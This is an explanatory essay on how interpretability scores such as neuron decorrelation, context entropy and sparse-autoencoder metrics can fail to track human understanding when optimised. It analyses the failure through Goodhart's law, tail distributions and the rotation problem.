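# When Optimising an Interpretability Metric Fails to Make a Model More Interpretable

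## Interpretability scores and what they stand for

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to work out, in terms a person can follow, how neural networks produce their outputs. A network such as a language model learns its behaviour from data, so its developers can read every number inside it without knowing what the numbers mean. To judge whether one network is easier to understand than another, researchers usually rely on a score, which a computer can calculate and which they believe correlates with understandability. Some also train the network to improve its score. The score can then improve while the network stays just as hard to understand or becomes harder.

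### Neurons, features and superposition

The neurons here are the hidden units of a network's MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, these layers alternate with attention layers. For each token of text (a word or a piece of one), every neuron computes a number, its activation, and researchers say the neuron fires when this number is far from zero. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French".

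A model would be simplest to interpret if each neuron stood for one feature. A neuron that responds to only one feature is called monosemantic, and one that responds to several is called polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a polysemantic neuron in a tiny transformer with one MLP layer of 512 neurons. It fires for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text, so someone who knows only that it fired knows very little about the input.

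The usual explanation for why training produces such a neuron is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons, so that features share neurons. Korean text and HTTP requests hardly ever appear in the same place, so one neuron can respond to both with little loss of information, because the other neurons that fire with it indicate which of the two is present. Features that share neurons interfere when they occur together, but this seldom happens if most features are rare. Arabic script, for example, accounts for 0.13% of the tokens in the training data of Bricken and colleagues. No single neuron in their model represents it, but they found it as a direction, a weighted combination in which 27 neurons have substantial weights.

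Polysemanticity is something researchers observe, and superposition is a hypothesis about its cause. Bricken and colleagues show with a small calculation that polysemanticity can occur without superposition. In their example, four equally common contexts, A to D, never overlap, and each is followed by its own characteristic next token. The model has one neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. The polysemantic neuron gives the lower loss, and superposition cannot be the reason because there is no other neuron for it to overlap with.

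Cammarata also disputes the hypothesis directly in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay of October 2026. He argues that architectural faults and weak tools explain the famous polysemantic neurons of early vision models, and that most neurons in current language models have one main function. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that superposition probably occurs in the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to, but not in the neurons. The question is unsettled, and it matters here because several of the scores below assume superposition.

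### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions and not neurons, researchers need a way to find the directions. For this they train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network, after the model itself is finished. The SAE approximates the vector $\mathbf{x}$ of a layer's activations as a sum, $\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$. Each $\mathbf{d}_i$ is a fixed direction from a large dictionary, $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is a non-negative number that measures how strongly that direction is present, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant offset. A latent is one dictionary entry, with its direction and its activation. Bricken and colleagues concentrated on a dictionary of 4,096 latents for their 512 neurons. Training minimises the loss $\lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})$. The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance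 between the SAE's output and the real activations. The second term penalises each active latent in proportion to its strength, which pushes most latents to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. If training succeeds, a Korean sentence activates a latent for Korean and a web request activates a different one, even though both activate the same neuron.

### Why researchers measure something else

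It is hard to say whether all has gone well, because that loss doesn't measure human understanding. Researchers want a person to be able to correctly understand what part of a network does. We call this the goal. To measure it directly, a person would have to form a belief about each unit, and somebody else would have to check that belief against the truth. Nobody knows the truth for a real language model. There are also far too many units, since even the toy model above has thousands of latents.

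Researchers also disagree on what would count as success. *Towards Monosemanticity* asks for a description of when a unit is active that holds up on diverse text, an account of its downstream effects that fits that description, and enough units to explain a good part of what the layer does. The essay *A Taxonomy of Training-Time Interpretability* lists sparsity, disentanglement, linearity and modularity as the working criteria in the literature, but says none of them is enough alone. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that whether a unit is called "monosemantic" can depend on what one counts as a single concept. Cammarata describes a neuron that began as a detector for the letters "iy", grew to cover "diy", and ended up firing for "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A rater who sees only the finished neuron may well count three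 concepts, while one who watched it develop may count one.

How interpretable a neuron seems also depends on whether one looks at the inputs that activate it or at its effect on the output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found a neuron in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that is active both for a password-cracking program and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron promotes the word "John" in the output (the program is John the Ripper).

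So researchers use proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for the goal. Bricken and colleagues spent a long time looking for a single proxy that could guide their work the way test loss guides ordinary machine learning, and reported that they found none satisfactory.

### The proxies and their assumptions

Correlation between neurons is the most mathematical of the proxies in use. Two neurons whose activations rise and fall together carry partly the same information, and shared features are one way for this to happen, so low correlation looks like a sign that the sharing has stopped. Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, spell the reasoning out. In a linear toy model with independent inputs, neurons that do not overlap have uncorrelated activations, and on that basis they adopt decorrelation as a stand-in for monosemanticity. The assumption is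 that the inference also runs in the other direction, from uncorrelated to monosemantic, and the toy model does not supply that step. A neuron for Korean text and HTTP requests could be uncorrelated with a neuron for recipes and chess notation, and both would be polysemantic. (The word "decorrelation" also covers more than one quantity. In their measurements on the language model Llama-2, Yan and colleagues compare the activations that different texts produce, while the essay *Training for Interpretability* penalises correlation between different neurons.)

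Context entropy comes closer to measuring meaning. *Training for Interpretability* sorts text into semantic categories and measures how evenly each neuron's activation is spread over them. High entropy means that the neuron fires about equally across the categories, and the essay treats low entropy as specialisation. This assumes that the categories are the ones a person would use. The neuron in the running example gets a bad score if citations, dialogue, web requests and Korean are four separate categories. If citations and web requests are grouped as "technical text", its score improves even though the neuron hasn't changed. The metric can also miss a specialised neuron. If the categories were subjects, a neuron that fires for past-tense verbs on every subject would look unspecialised, even though it is easy to describe.

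The standard metrics for SAEs are L0, the average number of latents active at once, and reconstruction error. The case for keeping L0 low rests on two plausible beliefs, that any given piece of text involves only a few of the many features a model represents, and that people follow a short list more easily than a long one. Neither guarantees that the items on the short list mean anything, and the one-neuron calculation above gives a result that is extremely sparse but polysemantic. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applies a related count to neurons, measuring how many a model must keep on each token to predict almost as well as it does with all of them. Within the Gemma 3 family, larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a much larger number of them, so whether they count as sparser depends on which figure one reports.

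Reconstruction error is meant to catch an SAE that gives a short, readable but badly incomplete account of a model's activations. Relying on it assumes that a reconstruction close to the original activations also preserves what the model uses. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, doubted that the SAEs of the time met even this standard. Bushnaq estimated that inserting one into a model's residual stream usually cut performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the compute, and said that reporting the damage on a linear scale, as papers did, hid it. Low error also isn't evidence of readability, since a dictionary larger than the layer could in principle copy the activations straight through. For this reason, one reply to Bushnaq proposed explainability as a separate axis of quality. In another, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda wrote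 that "we just don't know how to evaluate SAE quality".

Both numbers rest on the premise that features are directions. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) challenges this premise with a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks when added to its activations at four different strengths. If direction alone does not determine meaning, an SAE could score well on L0 and reconstruction and still misdescribe the model.

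Auto-interpretability scores use written descriptions, but no person takes part. A language model reads passages on which a unit fires and writes a description. A model then uses only that description to predict where the unit will fire in other text, and the score measures how well the predictions match the actual firing. This assumes that a description that predicts firing would also give a person the right idea of what the unit does. The difficulty of the test depends on the comparison text. For example, the description "foreign languages or web code" might be enough to tell passages that fire the neuron in the running example from random English prose quite well, but it would miss half of what the neuron does. The "John" neuron shows a different gap, since an automated description of when it activates does not mention John.

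Quick human ratings are the closest of these proxies to the goal. *Training for Interpretability* classified 20 neurons from each network as monosemantic or polysemantic, based on the ten examples that activated each neuron most. This assumes that the strongest examples represent the rest and that first impressions are correct, and neither assumption is safe. When the Arabic-script latent of Bricken and colleagues is strongly active, 98% of the tokens are in Arabic script, but only 25% are when it is barely active. They also mention features that made no sense to them at first but did after a longer look. A rating made in half a minute measures how quickly a rater can think of an explanation for a unit, which is related to understanding the unit but not the same.

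### Goodhart's law and three uses of a metric

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once authorities try to use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing in 1997 about audits of British universities, gave Goodhart's law its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A measure does tend to become less reliable once people use it as a target, but Strathern's wording is too strong if taken literally, since some targets go on measuring what they measured before. Later writers distinguish four ways in which a measure can become less reliable when it is used as a target.

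How much less reliable a metric becomes should depend on how hard researchers optimise it. The lightest use of a metric is to report the score of a network trained for other reasons, which leaves the network unchanged. For example, Cammarata reports an estimate that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive and negative activations of a neuron, taken separately) have one main function, and adds that such a cleanliness score is too imprecise to optimise directly.

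Selecting by a metric applies more optimisation pressure. The researcher trains several networks or SAEs and keeps the ones that score best. Bricken and colleagues did roughly this across dozens of dictionaries, though they used several signals together, including manual inspection, reconstruction loss and the share of tokens on which each latent fires. Selection can only choose among the candidates that training produced, so the damage is limited if few of them score well because of some quirk. The damage grows with the number of candidates and rounds of selection.

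Training on the metric is different in degree, and perhaps in kind. The researcher adds the score to the loss, and gradient descent then adjusts every parameter at each step to lower the total. Yan and colleagues add a decorrelation term to the training of a language model in this way, with a penalty weight of 0.0001. *Training for Interpretability* does it with both correlation and context entropy, over 50,000 steps. Training can now use any easy way to improve the score, including ways that no researcher has thought of, and a way that also makes the neurons clearer has no advantage unless it is the easiest.

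The sparsity term in an ordinary SAE trains only the SAE, so at worst it gives a misleading picture of an unchanged language model. *A Taxonomy of Training-Time Interpretability* describes a variant that trains the two together and passes the SAE's reconstruction error back to the language model, so the model itself can change to suit the SAE.

### Two ways for a score to fail

When a network has a better score but is no easier to understand, Goodhart's law is often the wrong diagnosis, because the score may never have tracked understanding. Bricken and colleagues tried a measure based on information theory, under which the best SAE would be the one that minimised the total information of the autoencoder and the data together. The measure did not generally agree with their own sense of which features were interpretable, since SAEs with hundreds of latents active at once could score better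 than much sparser ones. They noticed this and stopped using it as a guide. Had they trained on it and got unreadable latents, people would have blamed optimisation for a fault the measure already had.

Strictly, Goodhart's law concerns a score that tracked the goal until someone optimised it. Context entropy could behave like this. Among networks trained in the ordinary way, neurons with low entropy may well be the specialised ones. But a network trained on the score could learn to mix only things that fall in the same category. If the list has a category for "other", a neuron can respond to both Korean text and HTTP requests without raising its entropy. The taxonomy essay imagines a more extreme case, in which a neuron fires on exactly one type of token, but the type is arbitrary and means nothing to a person.

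The two failures need different remedies. Optimising less strongly won't fix a score that was never valid, so that score has to be replaced. If the score became invalid only under optimisation, it may still be suitable for reporting or for use as a penalty with a small weight. Researchers can distinguish the two failures by comparing the score with human understanding, both in networks that were optimised for it and in networks that were not. An experiment that tests only optimised networks can show that the score failed, but not which failure occurred.

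When researchers optimise a proxy, the goal it stands for may rise, stay the same, or fall. Nobody can observe the goal directly, so finding out which happened requires a second measure that bears on the same goal and that the training did not optimise. *Towards Monosemanticity* had such a measure: when Bricken and colleagues switched off the Arabic latent, the model got worse at predicting Arabic text. The SAE's training had not rewarded this result, because the SAE learned only from the layer's activations and never from the model's output.

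## The mathematics of optimising a proxy

Even without a second measure, it is possible to work out how the goal should respond when researchers optimise a proxy, given some assumptions about how the two are connected. The simplest model writes the proxy as

$$M = G + \xi,$$

where $G$ is the goal and $\xi$ (the Greek letter xi) is the discrepancy, meaning everything that moves the score without moving the goal. For an interpretability metric, $G$ would be how well a person can understand a network, on some numerical scale, and $M$ would be the network's score, with the sign chosen so that higher is better.

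### The normal case

Suppose a researcher trains many networks, and that $G$ and $\xi$ vary independently across them, each with a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). The score then has variance 2, and its covariance with the goal is 1, so

$$E[G \mid M = m] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(G,M)}{\mathrm{Var}(M)}\,m = \frac{m}{2}.$$

On average, half of a high score reflects understandability and the other half is luck. The best-scoring of 100 networks would have an average score of about 3.5 and an average understandability of about 1.8. For the best of 10,000, the averages would be about 5.4 and 2.7. A researcher who took the score at face value would overestimate understandability in both cases. But in this model, selecting on the score never lowers understandability on average, and stricter selection raises it.

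Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend the calculation to a goal and a discrepancy that are correlated. If the goal $G$ has variance $a$, the discrepancy $\xi$ has variance $b$ and their covariance is $c$, the expected goal among networks that score above a high threshold $m$ grows like $\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m$. With $a=b=1$ and $c=0$ the fraction is ½ again. They assume that the goal varies more than the discrepancy, which keeps the fraction positive. Without that assumption it can be negative. For example, $a=1$, $b=4$ and $c=-1.5$ give −¼, so the expected goal falls as the threshold rises. But in that case the score was a bad measure even before anybody optimised it, because it was negatively correlated with the goal.

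In the normal case, the score does get worse at ranking the networks that remain. The correlation between score and goal is 0.71 across all networks, about 0.30 among the top 1% by score, and about 0.19 among the top one in a million. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that this correlation tends to zero as selection gets stricter, but extremely slowly.

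### Heavy tails

These results depend on the thin tails of the normal distribution, which mean that extreme discrepancies practically never occur. Extreme values are much more common under a power law, because doubling a large value only divides the chance of exceeding it by a constant. El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyse several combinations of goal and discrepancy, and track how the correlation between $G$ and $M$ among the top-scoring candidates changes as the selected fraction shrinks.

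In their mildest case of failure, the goal is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the discrepancy is exponentially distributed. If the discrepancy averages 0.1, the expected goal rises from 0.5 to 0.9 as selection gets stricter, after which further selection raises only the discrepancy. They call this a weak Goodhart's law because further optimisation neither improves nor harms the goal.

If the discrepancy follows a power law instead, the expected goal first rises with the threshold and then falls back to where it started. To reach a score of $m$, a candidate with the best possible goal needs a discrepancy of $m-1$, and a candidate with the worst needs $m$. Suppose the chance that the discrepancy exceeds $x$ falls as $1/x^3$. Then the good candidate is 8 times as likely as the bad one to reach a score of 2, but only 1.4 times as likely to reach 10 and 1.03 times as likely to reach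 100. At extreme thresholds, the successful candidates have nearly the same distribution of goal values as a random sample. Before that point, the correlation turns negative, because a power-law discrepancy that exceeds a given level tends to exceed it by an amount proportional to that level. Candidates with a low goal need a larger discrepancy, so those that succeed overshoot by more. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a strong Goodhart's law.

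When the goal also has a power-law tail, the outcome depends on which tail is heavier. If the goal's tail is heavier, the correlation tends to 1 and strict selection works very well. If the discrepancy's tail is much heavier, the correlation turns negative, though possibly only under very strict selection. In one numerical example, the harm begins only at about the top one in four million.

A high correlation in ordinary use is therefore weak evidence that a measure is safe to optimise. For heavy-tailed discrepancies, El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough rule that one should not select a smaller fraction of candidates than $\sqrt{1/\rho^2 - 1}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation across all candidates. Under this rule, a correlation of 0.9 is enough to select roughly the top half of candidates by the measure, while selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. They also simulate a recommendation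 algorithm with a measure that underestimates how addictive the content is. The measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.8 across 100,000 versions of the algorithm. The version that does best on the goal scores 56,539 on it, while the version that does best on the measure scores 986 on the goal.

The worst results occur when the discrepancy depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the discrepancy has the same mean and variance at every level of the goal but a heavier tail where the goal is worse, and there the expected goal falls without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi give another, in which large discrepancies tend to occur together with small values of the goal, and the expected goal falls to its minimum. Oddly, it falls faster there when the tail of the discrepancy is lighter, so a heavy tail is not the only thing to worry about. They sort the possible outcomes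 into four:

| Outcome | Expected goal under ever stricter selection | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Rises to its maximum, and the score stays informative | Independent; the goal has the heavier tail |
| Benign | Rises to its maximum, although the correlation with the score tends to zero | Goal and discrepancy both normal |
| Weak | Stays below some level short of its maximum | Independent; light-tailed goal, heavy-tailed discrepancy |
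| Strong | Falls to its minimum | Large discrepancies occur where the goal is low |

(The terms shifted between the two papers. The power-law case that ends where it started counts as strong in the 2024 paper, because the correlation turns negative, but as weak in the 2025 one.)

It is hard to say which row an interpretability metric belongs in. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can know this in advance for any objective that stands in for human intentions, because the tail of the discrepancy is unknown if the goal can't be measured. They conclude that the strong case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI systems. The measurement problem applies to interpretability too, but the default transfers less easily. Many interpretability scores are bounded (a correlation penalty cannot go below zero), and understanding has no natural unit, so whether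 a tail counts as heavy depends partly on the scale one chooses. For a bounded score, it is more useful to ask which networks attain the best possible value. This question has an exact answer for decorrelation, given below.

### Four mechanisms

The tail results describe how far a proxy can drift from its goal, but not why. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which often occur together.

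Regressional Goodhart is the effect in the normal case above. Anyone who selects on an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidates will be better than average, but they won't be the best players. Similarly, the SAE that ranks first out of fifty on an auto-interpretability score probably leads partly because its comparison texts were easy. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact measure, though it is also the easiest to correct for, by discounting high scores.

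Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation leaves the range in which people observed the connection between proxy and goal. The connection may fail there either because it was a simplification that held well enough in the ordinary range, or because the world works differently outside it. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds above its design limit. L0 could fail in a similar way. Going from 500 active latents to 50 may well make an SAE easier to read, but going from 5 to 1 means a single latent has to represent everything in a passage.

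Causal Goodhart occurs when intervening on a proxy, or on something that affects it, breaks the proxy's connection to the goal. For example, changing students' grades doesn't change what they have learned. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a version for reward models, which are networks that learn to predict which answers people will prefer. If informative answers tend to be both long and good, the reward model may learn to reward length, and optimising against it then produces longer answers that are no better. The same could happen with decorrelation. Suppose that having plenty of neurons makes a network's neurons both specialised and uncorrelated, and that this explains why the two properties go together. A penalty on correlations could then reduce them without adding neurons, so the neurons might not become more specialised.

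Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent with its own goals. The standard example is the bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed cobras. A company would be such an agent if a regulator graded its models on an interpretability score, but gradient descent is not one.

Regressional and extremal failures can occur when a researcher uses a metric only to choose among finished networks. A researcher who trains on the metric also risks causal failure, which requires an intervention, because training changes the network.

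### What a proxy leaves out

The equation $M = G + \xi$ treats the discrepancy as a single number with no structure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give it structure by asking what happens when a proxy covers some of the things people care about and omits others.

In their model, the state of the world has $L$ attributes, and a person's utility increases with each of them. All the attributes draw on shared resources, and this constraint limits how high they can go together. The proxy depends on fewer than $L$ attributes and increases with each of those. Every attribute has a lower bound.

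They first prove that if optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lower bound. A state with an omitted attribute above its minimum cannot be optimal, because the optimiser could lower that attribute a little, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy, and get a better score.

This is harmless if the minimum is tolerable. Their main theorem gives conditions under which harm is certain. For every level of utility, the set of states that are both feasible and at least that good must be compact, which loosely means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Given some technical conditions, diminishing returns to every attribute ensure this. At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough. Optimising any incomplete proxy then eventually pushes utility below any chosen level, and a better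 optimisation algorithm doesn't prevent this.

Their example is a system that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Utility is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5. If the proxy contains only revenue and engagement, optimisation drives these two to about 7.1 each and the others to zero, which gives a utility of about 14.1. Utility rises at first, then levels off and falls. If diversity and well-being were high at the start, utility ends lower than it began.

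Whether interpretability fits this model depends mostly on whether its attributes compete. A readable neuron might plausibly have low correlation with other neurons, respond in narrow contexts, behave consistently at weak activations and have understandable effects on the output. A metric usually covers one of these attributes. If they compete for a network's limited capacity, training for one will tend to erode the rest. But they may not compete. If making neurons less correlated also narrowed the contexts they respond to, the omitted attribute would improve too, and the theorem would not apply. The theorem also describes the limit of optimisation, whereas real training stops after a set number of steps and has to satisfy a task loss.

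Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give two remedies. If the optimiser can hold the omitted attributes constant, raising the proxy's value also raises utility. If it can't, a person can keep revising the proxy so that it always covers the attributes that matter most in the current state, and stop optimising when improvement is no longer certain. This second remedy works as long as optimisation is slow compared with the revisions and doesn't waste resources.

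### Decorrelation and rotation

A decorrelation penalty is simple enough that one can describe every solution with a perfect score. Yan and colleagues write their penalty as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dec}} = \lVert \mathbf{z}\mathbf{z}^\top - \mathbf{I} \rVert_F^2,$$

where $\mathbf{z}$ holds the activations, $\mathbf{I}$ is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere) and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of all entries. Take the version that compares neurons, let each have mean zero, and average $\mathbf{z}\mathbf{z}^\top$ over many inputs. The result is the covariance matrix of the neurons. The penalty is then zero exactly when every neuron has variance 1 and no two neurons are correlated.

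Now let $\mathbf{s}$ be a vector of independent features, each with mean zero and variance 1, so that its covariance matrix is $\mathbf{I}$. If each neuron carries one feature, then $\mathbf{z} = \mathbf{s}$ and the penalty is zero. But take any rotation matrix $\mathbf{R}$, for which $\mathbf{R}\mathbf{R}^\top = \mathbf{I}$ by definition, and let the neurons carry $\mathbf{z} = \mathbf{R}\mathbf{s}$ instead. Then

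$$\mathrm{Cov}(\mathbf{z}) = \mathbf{R}\,\mathrm{Cov}(\mathbf{s})\,\mathbf{R}^\top = \mathbf{R}\mathbf{R}^\top = \mathbf{I},$$

and the penalty is still zero. For two features and a rotation of 45 degrees, the neurons are

$$z_1 = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad z_2 = \frac{s_1 + s_2}{\sqrt 2}.$$

Each neuron has variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. If $s_1$ is Korean text and $s_2$ is HTTP requests, each neuron responds equally strongly to the two, which is as polysemantic as two neurons can be with two features. Yet the penalty is the same as if one neuron responded only to Korean text and the other only to HTTP requests.

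With two features there is one angle to choose, and only multiples of 90 degrees give pure neurons. With $n$ features there are $n(n-1)/2$ angles, which is 130,816 for 512 neurons. The pure codes differ from one another only in the order and sign of the neurons, so they are isolated points in that space. A network that satisfied the penalty would therefore almost certainly end up with mixed neurons unless something else favoured pure ones. In the small language model experiment in *Training for Interpretability*, correlation fell while the neurons became more polysemantic.

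The rotation also exposes a gap in the first step of Yan and colleagues' argument for decorrelation. They treat neurons as monosemantic when the weight matrix $\mathbf{W}$ makes $\mathbf{W}^\top\mathbf{W}$ diagonal, but the 45-degree rotation also meets this condition, since $\mathbf{R}^\top\mathbf{R} = \mathbf{I}$. The condition makes the feature directions orthogonal, which rules out superposition, but it does not align them with individual neurons. The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* draws the same distinction and lists orthogonal features that are not aligned with neurons as one of three ways to get polysemantic neurons without superposition.

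### Features that are themselves correlated

So far, the penalty has been the same for pure and mixed neurons. When features are correlated, it is lower for mixed neurons. Suppose $s_1$ means that a text is a recipe, $s_2$ means that it gives quantities in grams, and the two have a correlation of 0.6. Pure neurons have the same correlation, so both off-diagonal entries of their covariance matrix are 0.6, and the penalty is 2 × 0.6² = 0.72.

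To bring the penalty to zero, the network has to remove the correlation, and it can only do so by mixing. The most even-handed way is to multiply $\mathbf{s}$ by the inverse square root of its covariance matrix. That matrix has eigenvalues 1.6 and 0.4, so the inverse square root has $\tfrac12(1/\sqrt{1.6} + 1/\sqrt{0.4}) \approx 1.19$ on the diagonal and $\tfrac12(1/\sqrt{1.6} - 1/\sqrt{0.4}) \approx -0.40$ off it:

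$$z_1 \approx 1.19\,s_1 - 0.40\,s_2, \qquad z_2 \approx 1.19\,s_2 - 0.40\,s_1.$$

The former recipe neuron now responds less to a recipe that lists grams than to one that doesn't. Other solutions exist, such as keeping the first neuron pure and making the second $1.25\,s_2 - 0.75\,s_1$. But no solution keeps both pure, because two live neurons that each represent one of these features must be correlated.

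Features in language are usually correlated, so this matters more than the rotation result. How much it matters in a given network depends on the penalty weight. At Yan and colleagues' weight of 0.0001, one such pair adds only 0.00007 to the loss, but a layer with thousands of neurons has millions of pairs.

### What independent component analysis adds

The rotation problem is an old one in signal processing. In the cocktail party problem, several microphones each record a different mixture of several voices, and the task is to recover the separate voices. The usual solution, explained in *A Tutorial on Independent Component Analysis* (Shlens, 2014), models the recordings as $\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{A}\mathbf{s}$ and splits the unknown mixing matrix $\mathbf{A}$ into a rotation, a stretch and another rotation, $\mathbf{A} = \mathbf{U}\mathbf{\Sigma}\mathbf{V}^\top$. If the sources are uncorrelated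 and have variance 1, the covariance of the recordings is $\mathbf{U}\mathbf{\Sigma}^2\mathbf{U}^\top$. This does not depend on $\mathbf{V}$, so no amount of covariance data can determine $\mathbf{V}$. Whitening, which removes all correlations, therefore leaves one rotation unknown. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) describes whitening as solving half the problem, since a rotation has about half as many free parameters as an arbitrary matrix.

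Finding the remaining rotation requires statistics beyond the second order, which covers only averages of products of two activations. In Shlens's worked example, the mutual information between the two recovered signals falls to zero at a rotation of 45 degrees, which separates them. Higher-order statistics also expose the mixed neurons above. Suppose that each feature is absent 90% of the time, and otherwise equally likely to be $\sqrt{10}$ or $-\sqrt{10}$. The 45-degree neurons are uncorrelated, but their activations are equal in size whenever just one feature is present. The average of $z_1^2 z_2^2$ is 4.5, whereas it would be 1 if the neurons were independent.

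A penalty on statistical dependence would thus be better founded than a penalty on correlation, but it also has limits. *Measure Transformed Independent Component Analysis* (2013) states the known theorem that independent sources can be recovered, up to order and scale, if and only if at most one of them has a normal distribution. The condition is needed because a cloud of independent normal variables looks the same after any rotation. Rare features are far from normal, so they should meet it. The method's other assumptions fit language models less well. It requires independent features, which recipes and grams are not. Shlens also lists having more sources than measurements, the situation described by the superposition hypothesis, among the cases where the method fails.

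### What the linear argument leaves out

The derivations above assume that neurons can take any value and that only the penalty distinguishes one rotation from another. Neither assumption is generally true of a trained network.

Many networks have neurons whose activations cannot go below zero. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (2022) shows that this restriction, combined with a penalty on activity, leads single neurons to specialise in single factors. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact conditions under which this happens in a linear network that must encode its features and reconstruct them perfectly with the lowest total of squared activations and squared weights. For example, suppose two uncorrelated features, $s_1$ and $s_2$, each range from −1 to 1. A neuron that encodes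 only one feature needs a constant offset of 1 to stay non-negative, so two such neurons use 1² + 1² = 2 units of energy on offsets. A mixed neuron that carries $s_1 + s_2$ needs an offset of 2 if both features can be at their minimum together, which takes 4 units. But if their sum never falls below −1, an offset of 1 is enough, which takes 1 unit, so mixing uses less energy.

Whether neurons are pure therefore depends mainly on whether the extreme values of the features occur in every combination, and much less on correlation. A single data point can change the result. Suppose that "recipe" and "grams" each take the values −1 and 1 equally often and agree 80% of the time. They correlate at 0.6, but all four combinations occur, so by the condition of Dorrell and colleagues the code with the lowest penalty has pure neurons. Here the ordinary penalty on activity already favours readable neurons,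 and a decorrelation penalty would work against it. In their experiments with nonlinear networks, too, removing the extreme combinations from the data mixed the neurons far more than adding correlations while keeping the full range.

The theorem does not show that non-negativity makes decorrelation work in language models. It requires more neurons than features, which is the opposite of superposition. Yan and colleagues also take their Llama activations from a linear branch of the MLP layer, before it is multiplied by a gate, so the values can be negative.

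The analysis also omits the task loss. In a purely linear network the next layer can undo any rotation, so pure and mixed codes do the task equally well. Real networks apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so a rotation generally changes what the network computes, and the two codes can have different task losses. The mixed code can have the lower loss, as the polysemantic neuron did in the one-neuron example from *Towards Monosemanticity*. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, 2022) found that some small networks could become more monosemantic without any increase in loss, by settling in a different local minimum. In such cases an added penalty could determine which solution the network learns, so it is important that the penalty is lower for the more monosemantic one.

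### Context entropy

Correlation involves no information about what a neuron responds to. Context entropy does, through a list of categories of text. It is

$$H = -\sum_c p(c)\,\log_2 p(c),$$

where $p(c)$ is the share of a neuron's total activation that falls in category $c$. With four categories, a neuron that spreads its activation evenly has $p(c) = 0.25$ throughout and $H = 2$ bits, the maximum. A neuron with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 has $H \approx 0.36 + 3 \times 0.33 \approx 1.36$ bits. A neuron that fires in one category only has $H = 0$. The penalty is the average of $H$ over the neurons.

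Coarser categories can lower $H$ without the neuron becoming more specialised. If the polysemantic neuron from *Towards Monosemanticity* responded equally to its four contexts, grouping citations and web requests as technical text would lower its $H$ from 2 bits to 1.5. A neuron that responded only to different kinds of technical text would have an $H$ of zero.

Less obviously, uneven category frequencies can give a more selective neuron a worse score. Suppose that 70% of the training text is narrative and the other three categories make up 10% each. A neuron that fires equally strongly on every token has activation shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, so it scores 1.36 bits, the same as the specialised neuron above, although it is not selective at all. A neuron that fires seven times as strongly on dialogue, one of the rare categories, as on everything else has shares of about 0.44, 0.44, 0.06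 and 0.06, and scores 1.54 bits. This fault is present before any optimisation, and it is easy to fix by using the average activation per token in each category instead of the total. The unselective neuron then scores 2 bits and the selective one 1.36.

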